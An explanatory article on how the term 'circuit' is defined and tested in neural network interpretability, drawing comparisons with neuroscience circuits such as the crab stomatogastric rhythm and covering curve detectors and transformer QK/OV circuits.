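# The term "circuit" in neural network interpretability and attempts to define it

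## Networks as graphs, and two ways to read the word "circuit"

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network that carries out an identifiable function, such as detecting a curve in an image or working out which person a sentence refers to. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct its workings afterwards, and they report much of what they find as circuits.

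Reported circuits vary a good deal in what they consist of. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small arrives at the name "Mary" when it has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its circuit was a set of 26 attention heads, components that move information between words, and covered all sentences of this type. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same task in the same model, but traced circuits for single sentences and built them from features, which are patterns of activity that stand for properties of the text. The important heads agreed with the earlier result. But when the first two names were swapped, so that the sentence began "When John and Mary", the model gave the same answer through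 the same heads and a completely different set of features. Both papers could be right, since GPT-2 small has one circuit for this task if a circuit is a set of heads that covers every sentence of the type, and at least two if it is a set of features traced for a single sentence.

Newcomers run into the same difficulty. The person who opened the forum thread *What is a circuit?* had learned that a circuit is a subgraph of a network, but suspected that the word really meant a sequence of operations on features. Someone who was asked how crisp circuits are in practice replied that they are generally not crisp.

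### Neurons, layers and the transformer

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

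Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First the attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has twelve in each of its twelve layers, bring in information from other positions in the text. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is a block of ordinary neurons, transforms the list at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer amounts to:

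new stream = old stream + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

Finally, the model converts the stream at the last position into one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token. Researchers often measure performance by a logit difference, which in the example above is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

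Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, and a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 produced. The transformer can therefore be redrawn as a computational graph, in which the nodes are units that compute and the directed edges are values passing from one unit to another.

Single neurons often make poor nodes because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore prefer features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in the space of a layer's activations. The further the activations extend in a feature's direction, the more strongly the property is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right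 angles, so each neuron takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. To recover the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Ge and colleagues used lists of 24,576 directions for a stream 768 numbers wide. The nodes of their circuits therefore depend on this second network as well as on GPT-2.

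### Ablation and patching on a five-node graph

An invented network, small enough to compute by hand, shows what it takes to test a circuit.

```
In ═══► A ═══► C ═══► Out
 │                     ▲
 └───────► B ──────────┘
```

Node A doubles the input, B adds 4 to the input, C subtracts 1 from A, and Out adds B and C. For an input of 3, the activations are A = 6, B = 7 and C = 5, and the output is 12. The double lines mark a subgraph from In through A and C to Out, which a researcher might propose as the circuit behind the output.

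To test the proposal, she has to see what the subgraph does without B. Out still takes a number from B, so she must supply a replacement. Replacing a component's output in this way is called ablation, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation sets B to 0. Mean ablation sets B to its average over some reference inputs, which is 6 for inputs of 1, 2 and 3. Interchange ablation, which many papers call resample ablation, sets B to the value it takes on a different input, which is 5 if that input is 1.

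| Treatment of B | Value of B | Output | Share of original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 7 | 12 | 100% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 5 | 42% |
| Mean ablation | 6 | 11 | 92% |
| Interchange ablation | 5 | 10 | 83% |

The results differ because most of B's contribution is constant. Zero ablation removes the constant 4 along with everything else, while the other two forms keep it and remove only what varies from input to input. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later nodes may depend on a component's average output. Researchers who use interchange ablation usually repeat it with many other inputs and average the effects. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, this is not the same as mean ablation, which averages the activations before inserting them. The two procedures give the same result in the five-node graph because Out only adds, but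 they would generally give different results if Out were non-linear.

Patching uses the same operation to measure the effect of a set of activations. In the procedure described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher picks two inputs that differ in some chosen respect, runs the network on one and saves its activations, then runs it on the other while inserting some of the saved values. In the graph above, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. Inserting A's value from the run on 3 raises that output to 10, while inserting only B's value raises it to 8. Without patching, the outputs for the two inputs differ by 6, of which 4 comes through A and 2 through B.

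The components that patching identifies depend on the pair of inputs. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching with a prompt about the Louvre identifies the components that handle the landmark, whereas patching with an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that register the language. The direction of the patch matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a unit that fires only when both of the units feeding it fire. Restoring one feeding unit in a run where the behaviour is absent has no effect, because the other is still wrong, so only the final unit appears to matter. Disrupting either feeding unit in a working run breaks the behaviour, so all three units appear to matter. If either feeding unit is enough to make the final one fire, restoring identifies all three units and disrupting identifies only the final one.

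### What the loose definition leaves open

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph "responsible for some behavior", and most later papers use something close to this. They describe their notion as coarser than the one researchers on image networks proposed in 2020, in which the nodes were features. *MechRL* (2026) sets out the three usual steps for finding such a subgraph: choosing a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric; fixing the computational graph; and removing components for as long as the metric stays acceptable. These steps require at least six choices that the definition leaves open: the units, the edges, the task and its inputs, the ablation, the score, and the threshold.

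The units may be whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states that what the nodes and edges represent depends partly on the level of detail the user chooses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons for subject-verb agreement. That result could not be expressed in a graph whose nodes are heads and whole MLPs.

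A similar question is whether a circuit that includes a head also includes all of that head's outgoing edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared tests that kept every outgoing edge of a selected component with tests that kept only the edges the search had selected. Keeping every outgoing edge raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

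The task is a human concept, and researchers have to represent it with a dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that the usual methods do little to reveal a badly defined task. They mixed sums with prompts about which object is in which box. Separate circuits for the two tasks failed on each other's prompts, but the search on the mixed dataset still returned a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means a full match with the model.

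The choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct even when the researcher knows the algorithm in advance. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the edge, but interchange ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, so an analyst has to decide whether working out positions is part of it.

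In the five-node graph, the proposed circuit keeps 10 of the original 12 units of output under interchange ablation, or 83 per cent. A researcher could equally well measure how much it keeps of the gap between the two runs, whose outputs are 6 and 12. By that score it keeps 4 of the 6 units, or 67 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, which Rai and colleagues describe as a common choice, the circuit passes on the first score and fails on the second. Ablation methods also vary between studies. Miller and colleagues tabulated those used in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

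### The discovery view and the description view

One response is to treat these choices as matters of measurement. On the discovery view, a circuit is a structure in the network that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Training has already fixed the weights, and a poor choice of units or ablation only makes the analyst's description of the circuit less accurate. A stronger version holds that each task has only one such structure, or nearly so. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call this the functional anisotropy hypothesis and argue that most work on circuits assumes it without saying so.

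On the description view, a circuit's boundaries depend on the analyst's task, units and criteria. Makou and colleagues take a similar view when they call "circuit" an operational term whose definition intentionally depends on the method. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim about its circuit for verb agreement, which consists of the 18 neurons and one attention head that remained after what it describes as a series of choices. It presents them as a sparse representation of one route through the model and names other components that also carry the signal. Circuits are not arbitrary on this view, because once the analyst has decided to set B to zero, the network determines that the output falls to 5.

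No single kind of evidence settles the disagreement. If circuits are there to be found, independent methods should converge on them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ran two automated methods on six tasks in five models, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the method affected the result more than the task did. But *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) used no patching, instead tracing what makes each head attend where it does, and reported high overlap with circuits that patching had produced. Disagreement between two methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one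 of them may be bad.

Uniqueness is a harder test for the stronger version. Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that both complete the Mary-and-John sentences perfectly and share 4.1 per cent of their edges. A defender of the discovery view can answer that the network really contains several circuits for the task, but can then no longer speak of "the" circuit.

A real structure should also keep working on new inputs of the same kind. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested circuits from one variant on another. Both circuits carried over in 43 of 136 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. The failures may mean that a single task name covers several mechanisms. That would be a discovery about the network, but also a reason to doubt that circuits should be delimited by task. In a copying task, by contrast, Makou and colleagues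 found that circuits extracted with common and with rare tokens looked different but largely worked on each other's inputs.

Finally, removing the circuit for a task should damage that task more than others. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the result depended on what was used as a node. When the nodes were attention heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit, as found by one of their methods, lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits with individual neurons as nodes were much more specific to their task, but far less stable from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one example.

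## Neural circuits in neuroscience: the crab's stomach rhythm

Neuroscientists had been writing about circuits for decades when researchers studying image networks borrowed the word in 2020, partly from them and partly from systems biology. In neuroscience, a circuit is a group of neurons that researchers credit with a function and that connect through synapses, the contacts at which one neuron excites or inhibits another. Parker (2025), in *Neuronal Circuits*, describes circuits as assemblies of neurons that influence sensory, motor and cognitive functions. Because synapses are physical objects, an anatomist can trace the connections without knowing what they are for. Researchers need other evidence to identify the function, and they have sometimes revised their account of it while the connections stayed the same.

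### Loops, emotion and logic

Circuit diagrams of the brain go back to the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. Around 1890 he argued that neurons are separate cells and that signals cross each one in a fixed direction, from the receiving branches (dendrites) to the output fibre (axon). This rule let him work out where signals went and draw arrows on pictures of stained tissue to show their paths, as *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* (García-Lorenzo, Herreras and DeFelipe, 2025) explains.

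In 1938, his student Rafael Lorente de Nó described chains of neurons in the cerebral cortex that form closed loops, so a signal can keep circulating after the input has stopped. The psychologist Donald Hebb used these reverberating circuits to explain how the brain retains a stimulus after it ends. Brown (2026), in *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó on Donald O. Hebb's neuropsychological theory*, calls them the crucial element in Hebb's theory. In this case, the shape of the wiring suggested its function, since a loop is an obvious place to keep a signal.

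The wiring of the Papez circuit was a poorer guide to its function. In 1937 James Papez proposed that emotion is produced by a ring of brain structures running from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies, the anterior thalamic nuclei, the cingulate cortex and back to the hippocampus. Aggleton, Nelson and O'Mara (2022), in *Time to retire the serial Papez circuit*, describe how the function attributed to the ring changed. Damage to the fornix, the fibre bundle that leaves the hippocampus, was found to cause amnesia. Among patients with strokes in the thalamus, damage around the tract from the mammillary bodies was the best predictor of lasting memory loss. Researchers came to treat the ring as a memory circuit and kept using Papez's diagram.

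The diagram was also inaccurate. Only two of Papez's connections run in one direction, and the hippocampus also reaches the thalamus without going through the mammillary bodies. In rodents, many of the neurons that project to the mammillary bodies also branch to a part of the cortex that comes later in his sequence. The ring also leaves out structures that its members depend on, including a brainstem nucleus that helps supply the animal's sense of direction. An earlier anatomical review, *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion* (2017), concluded that the connections Papez described exist but that his serial circuit is misleading about both the flow of information and the function.

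The link to logic circuits came from Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician. A neuron either fires or does not, much as a proposition is either true or false. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, used this parallel to describe networks of idealised neurons in the language of logic. For example, a neuron that fires only when both its inputs fire computes "A and B", and one that fires when either does computes "A or B". Networks with loops needed more complicated logic. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, notes that historians have called the work integral to the design of digital computers.

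The function of such a network is exactly the logical expression it computes, but more than one network can compute the same expression. McCulloch and Pitts showed that for many pairs of assumptions about how neurons work, any network built on one assumption has a counterpart, built on the other, that behaves the same way.

### How the pyloric rhythm works

Real neurons are much harder to describe than these idealised ones, and physiologists have made the most progress with very small nervous systems. One of the best understood is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs, lobsters and related animals. It has few neurons, and researchers can recognise the same cell types from one animal to the next. They have mapped the connections by recording from the cells. One of the ganglion's outputs is the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of three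 bursts of activity that drives muscles at the rear of the stomach.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, describe the circuit in its simplest form. A pacemaker, made up of one anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, produces bursts by itself. It inhibits two kinds of follower, a single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. Each cycle begins with a pacemaker burst that silences the followers, which tend to fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends. LP recovers first and fires, then PY fires, and then the pacemaker starts again. In the lobsters that Prinz and colleagues recorded, a cycle took about 1.5 seconds on average.

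LP fires before PY partly because of its synapses. The AB neuron inhibits the followers through fast synapses, and the PD neurons inhibit them through slow ones. LP receives strong fast inhibition and weak slow inhibition, so it can fire soon after the pacemaker stops. In PY, the slow inhibition is stronger than the fast and takes longer to wear off. LP also inhibits the pacemaker, and LP and PY inhibit each other. Every chemical synapse in the circuit is inhibitory.

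People working on artificial networks would like this kind of explanation. It names the parts and their connections and shows why the bursts come in that order.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz and colleagues asked how precisely an animal must set the strengths of these synapses and the properties of these neurons. They built a computer model with three cells, one for the whole pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. Seven synapses joined them: a fast and a slow one from the pacemaker to each follower, one from LP back to the pacemaker, and one in each direction between LP and PY.

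Each synapse could take one of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a measure of how much current a synapse lets through), or one of six if it led to PY. A synapse of strength 0 is absent, while one of 100 nanosiemens almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage while active. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved plausibly in isolation. The pacemaker versions differed up to fourfold in their sodium conductance and fivefold in one of their potassium conductances. Four synapses with five settings, three with six, and 150 combinations of neurons give 5⁴ × 6³ × 150 = 20,250,000 models, and the team simulated all of them.

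They then applied two standards. The looser one required regular bursts in the right order, with a pause between the pacemaker's burst and LP's. The stricter one also required 15 measures of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, to fall within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters.

| Standard | Models that met it | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
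| Bursts in the right order, with the pause | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measures within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

Most models failed, so the rhythm depends on the parameters, but the successful models had very little in common. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a rhythm that met the stricter standard, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength from the lowest to the highest. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful models and is also weak in real animals.

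To narrow the target further, Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and collected, for each, the models that came within 10 per cent of it on all 15 measures. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 models, and most synapses still varied over the full range within each group. Models with identical synapses also produced completely different rhythms when their neurons differed, so knowing every connection and its strength would not have been enough to predict the output.

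These results are about models, and Prinz and colleagues call theirs only semi-realistic. They suggest that individual animals could differ widely in the same way, citing measurements in which membrane currents in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. They also acknowledge that a real circuit must keep working when chemical signals change its neurons and synapses, which could rule out many of the successful models. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is suitable for finding out how much real circuits vary. Later, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reached the conclusion in its title by starting with 100 different parameter sets that gave similar output in a modified version of the model.

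The 452,516 models are versions of one circuit if "circuit" means these cell types and their possible connections, but different circuits if it also includes the connection strengths. Even under the first definition, calling them one circuit is slightly imprecise, because some of the successful models had synapses of strength 0 and so lacked connections that others had.

The researchers also chose some of the circuit's boundaries themselves. Prinz and colleagues merged the AB and PD neurons into one cell and left out two other types, the ventricular dilator and inferior cardiac neurons, to keep the model simple. These choices were sensible, though the excluded neurons are just as real. Physical wiring limits what a circuit can contain, but researchers still have to decide how much of the wiring an explanation needs.

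### Does a circuit explain behaviour?

In larger nervous systems, researchers seldom have a map this good, and they often identify a circuit by intervening. If switching some neurons off stops a behaviour, they call the neurons necessary for it, and if switching them on produces the behaviour, they call them sufficient. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, objects to treating neurons that pass both tests as an explanation of the behaviour.

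Gomez-Marin writes that "to intervene is not to explain", and gives the example of a cat chasing a mouse. Suppose that activating some circuit makes the cat give chase. The circuit is sufficient only under certain background conditions, including that the cat's muscles, senses and remaining brain are working, and nobody has specified most of these conditions. Necessity is relative too, because another route might have produced the same behaviour in other circumstances. The results are usually averages over many trials and animals, so they may not hold for any particular one. The tests also measure whether the chase occurs, which reveals little about how it is organised.

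Interventions can also mislead about which neurons matter. Suppose neuron X inhibits an output neuron by 3 units and also silences neuron Z, which would otherwise inhibit the same output by 3 units. Switching X off removes its inhibition but lets Z inhibit the output by the same amount, so the output doesn't change and X appears to do nothing. Another problem is that living tissue can adapt to the damage.

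A more demanding approach is to reconstruct the circuit from its parts. Parker and Srivastava (2013), in *Dynamic systems approaches and levels of analysis in the nervous system*, set out the traditional criteria: identify the neurons in the circuit, establish which ones connect directly, and measure the properties of the cells and synapses. They see difficulties at every stage. Tests for membership can include neurons that do not belong and miss others that do. Neurons that fire in close succession may have no direct connection. Neurons classed together can differ so much that no single description fits them all.

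Parker and Srivastava argue that even a complete inventory would not fully explain a circuit, because feedback makes the whole behave in ways that the parts do not show separately. For example, two neurons that inhibit each other fire together in some circuits, although they would be expected to take turns. In *Neuronal Circuits*, Parker calls the conventional criteria reductionist and lists what may need to be added: changes in synapses over time, non-neuronal cells (glia), variation between individuals, and ephaptic signals, by which neurons affect each other without a synapse. The final check on a reconstructed circuit is usually a model that reproduces the behaviour. Prinz and colleagues' result shows that this check is weak unless the parameters have also been measured.

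Other neuroscientists regard circuits as the best explanations their field has. In *Sequencing the Connectome*, Zador, Dubnau and colleagues (2012) call circuit-level explanations of computation and behaviour "the gold standard". In one small circuit they describe, input neurons arranged in a row excite the output more when they fire from right to left than from left to right. Tracing the connections shows that the circuit detects the direction of movement, and why a few extra inhibitory connections would stop it from doing so.

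This answers part of Gomez-Marin's objection. He mainly objects to inferences from switching neurons on and off, whereas Zador and colleagues are describing cases where the wiring shows how the output is produced. The pyloric circuit is such a case, at least for the order of the bursts. But Zador and colleagues concede that most computations are not understood this precisely. They add that the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, has been of somewhat limited use because the worm's neurons change roles with the chemical state of the nervous system.

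### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can use almost the same interventions on artificial networks. Ablating a proposed circuit tests whether it is necessary for a task, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Gomez-Marin's point about the background also applies, because the result depends on what replaces the ablated parts, as it did in the five-node graph. But in an artificial network, researchers can specify the background exactly.

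Several of the biologist's other difficulties do not arise in artificial neural networks. Researchers can read every weight and every activation on every input. An ablation directly changes only its target, and the weights do not adapt to it. There are no glia or ephaptic signals, so the computational graph contains everything that affects the output. Components can still mask each other's effects, as X and Z did.

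Full access does not guarantee understanding either. In a trial run for the *Neural system prediction and identification challenge* (2013), 20 participants with experience in neuroscience received the complete connections and activity of model networks and could probe them freely. Only one participant came close to working out what a network did. That network had seven neurons, and the participant got that far mainly by studying the table of connections, a strategy that failed on the other networks.

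The lesson of the 20 million models applies only partly to artificial neural networks. It concerns different individuals that produce the same behaviour with different parameters, as separately trained networks might. But the two subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 belong to a single network with one set of weights. A later section discusses networks small enough to list every such circuit.

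The main thing artificial networks lack is sparse wiring. Zador and colleagues estimate that a typical neuron in the mouse cortex connects to about 1,000 of its 100 million potential partners, or one in 100,000. Missing connections therefore mark most of the boundary around a group of neurons. In a dense layer of an artificial network, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream also provides a direct path between every two attention heads in different layers, 9,504 pairs in all. An analyst who wants a smaller circuit therefore has to decide which connections are too weak to count.

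## Circuits read from the weights: curve detectors and induction heads

The researchers who brought the word "circuit" into the study of artificial networks examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred kinds of dog. They inspected its weights one connection at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying single neurons and even single weights as closely as biologists study cells. The article opened a series called the Distill Circuits thread, after the online journal that published it.

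### A definition without a task

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. An edge connects each pair of nodes in adjacent layers and carries the weight between them. For two directions n₁ and n₂, that weight is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the weight matrix between the two layers.

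The 2020 definition does not mention a task, dataset or score. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) later defined a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to a model's behaviour on a given task, so whether a group of components is a circuit depends on the task chosen. Under the 2020 definition, almost any connected set of neurons would count, including sets that do nothing of interest. In practice, Olah and colleagues wrote about closely linked features, often fewer than a dozen, whose weights made sense once they knew what the features were.

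*Zoom In* claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells from 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They meant the claims both as empirical statements about what networks are like and as normative statements about how it is useful to understand them. The empirical statements fit the discovery view, while the normative ones need only the description view.

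### How a curve detector works

The main example in *Zoom In* is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. A connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grid that connects an early, cruder curve detector to one of the ten is 5×5. When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid for two detectors with the same orientation, the strong positive weights formed the shape of the curve, and the weights around them were zero or slightly negative.

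A simplified grid with invented numbers shows how to read such a pattern. The later neuron here prefers arches:

```
0  0  2  0  0
0  2  0  2  0
2  0  0  0  2
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

Suppose the early detector outputs 1 wherever the image contains a short piece of arch. A complete arch puts a short piece at each of the five positions marked 2, so the later neuron receives 5 × 2 = 10. An isolated piece contributes only 2. The later neuron therefore fires strongly only when short curves line up along a longer one, each tangent to it. Olah and colleagues describe this as looking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

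Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. If one of them has weights of −2 there and fires at two of the five positions, it subtracts 4 from the total. This makes the later neuron more selective, because a piece that bends the wrong way is evidence against an arch. Early detectors with slightly different orientations excite the later neuron, and their weights are larger on the side of the arc they match better. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one member of the family to the next.

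This explanation covers the large weights. The ten neurons also receive input from line detectors and, through a long tail of small weights, from many other features. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in these connections that anything other than curves makes the neurons fire, but they write that they do not understand what many of the smaller weights do. They also set no minimum weight for a connection to count as part of the circuit.

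Reading even the large weights involves some interpretation. In this part of InceptionV1, signals pass through a narrow 1×1 layer before they reach the 5×5 one. The published grids show the product of both layers' weights and leave out the non-linear step between them, so each edge in the drawn circuit is a simplification of two. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this and find the product more useful to look at.

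### Seven arguments and a handwritten copy

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four concern the neurons' behaviour:

- Images generated to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible show curves.
- The photographs that excite it most contain curves in the expected orientation.
- It responds to drawn curves near its preferred orientation, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
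- When the researchers rotate an image that excites one detector, its response fades and the next detector's grows.

The remaining arguments depend on the circuit. The incoming weights implement a method for detecting curves, later neurons use the curve detectors' output to detect shapes like circles and spirals, and a person who understands the method can write weights that also detect curves.

This reasoning could be circular. Olah writes in his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that researchers can understand the weights only if they understand the neurons. If so, reading the weights cannot by itself establish what a neuron does. But the behavioural arguments do not rely on the weights, and the handwritten copy tests the reading, because a wrong reading would probably have produced neurons that failed to detect curves.

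*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes that copy. A small Python program set the roughly 50,000 weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the natural ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. The researchers also replaced the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and compared performance. The reading list *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* praises this step as part of a "gold standard" for interpretability.

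The copy was less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture. The described method is therefore enough to detect clean, drawn curves, but InceptionV1 must do something more to detect curves in photographs. Some of the unexplained small weights may be responsible. A matching output is better evidence here than it was for the models of the pyloric rhythm, because the researchers designed the copy from their reading of the learned weights.

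Later studies differ on what the nodes of this circuit should be. The ten neurons cover orientations unevenly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found further curve detectors that fill some of the gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both the neurons and the autoencoder features give a "fractured view" of a single continuous structure. Its method groups several directions into one block, and a single block covered every orientation. The block also explains why some curve neurons respond equally to orientations half a turn apart. They pick up a component of the block that repeats twice in each full turn. The same weights can therefore be described as representing curve orientation with ten nodes, more than ten, or one, depending on the method.

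### Motifs and universality

Olah and colleagues call recurring patterns of connection motifs, a term from systems biology. One motif is equivariance, seen in the rotating weights of the curve detectors. Another is unioning over cases, seen in a four-layer circuit for dog heads. One pathway in this circuit detects heads facing left, and a mirror-image pathway detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and some neurons in the final layer respond to heads facing either way. According to Olah's slides, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, as expected if the circuit works this way. Olah and colleagues note that parts of the head also influence the final neurons through connections that bypass both pathways, but they leave these out of their main description.

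Superposition also appears in their list of motifs. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This makes circuits hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. He also noted that researchers traditionally look for motifs in very sparse graphs, and he left open whether anything similar would work in neural networks.

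The claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks is known as universality, and it bears directly on the discovery view. If separately trained networks develop the same circuits, it becomes harder to attribute those circuits to the analyst's choices. (Harder, but not impossible, since someone who goes looking for curve detectors in every network may find them partly for that reason.)

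Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors in four different architectures, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. But these were features, and a circuit also includes the weights between them. They wrote that to establish that analogous circuits form, one would have to find matching features in several layers of several models and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features that act as curve detectors in vision transformers, a very different architecture from those four. These features were tested with drawn curves at varying angles. This result also supports the universality of features more than that of circuits.

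Olah and colleagues did not think that circuit research depended on universality. They thought that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

### QK and OV circuits

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and gave "circuit" a new meaning. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In a convolutional network, the weight between two positions is fixed, but an attention head moves information between positions that depend on the text. Its weights therefore have to determine both where the head attends and what it moves.

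Suppose a head is working at position i and can attend to position j. Call the residual stream at these positions x_i and x_j. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query and x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key. The attention score is the product of the two:

```
score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j
```

In a one-layer model, the stream that the head receives is simply the embedding of each token. If t_i is a list with a 1 in the place of the token at position i and 0 everywhere else, then x_i = W_E t_i, where W_E is the embedding matrix. Substituting this gives

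```
score(i, j) = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_j
```

The matrix in brackets is the head's QK circuit. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the attention score from one token to another. The softmax function then turns the scores at position i into shares, A(i, j), that add up to 1.

To determine what the head moves, it multiplies x_j by a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. The unembedding matrix W_U converts the result into logits, so the head's effect at position i is

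```
change in logits at i = sum over j of A(i, j) (W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_j
```

The matrix in brackets here is the OV circuit. Each entry gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. McCormick (2025) sees the novelty in pairing the output matrix with the value matrix. Standard code obscures this pairing because it applies the output matrices of all heads in one step. Elhage and colleagues leave out some rescaling and constant terms that they consider superficial.

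The two circuits can be separated. If a researcher records where every head attends and holds those patterns fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. The separation also explains some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", which helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV circuit depends only on the token that the head attends to, so attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" after either preposition. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their one-layer models.

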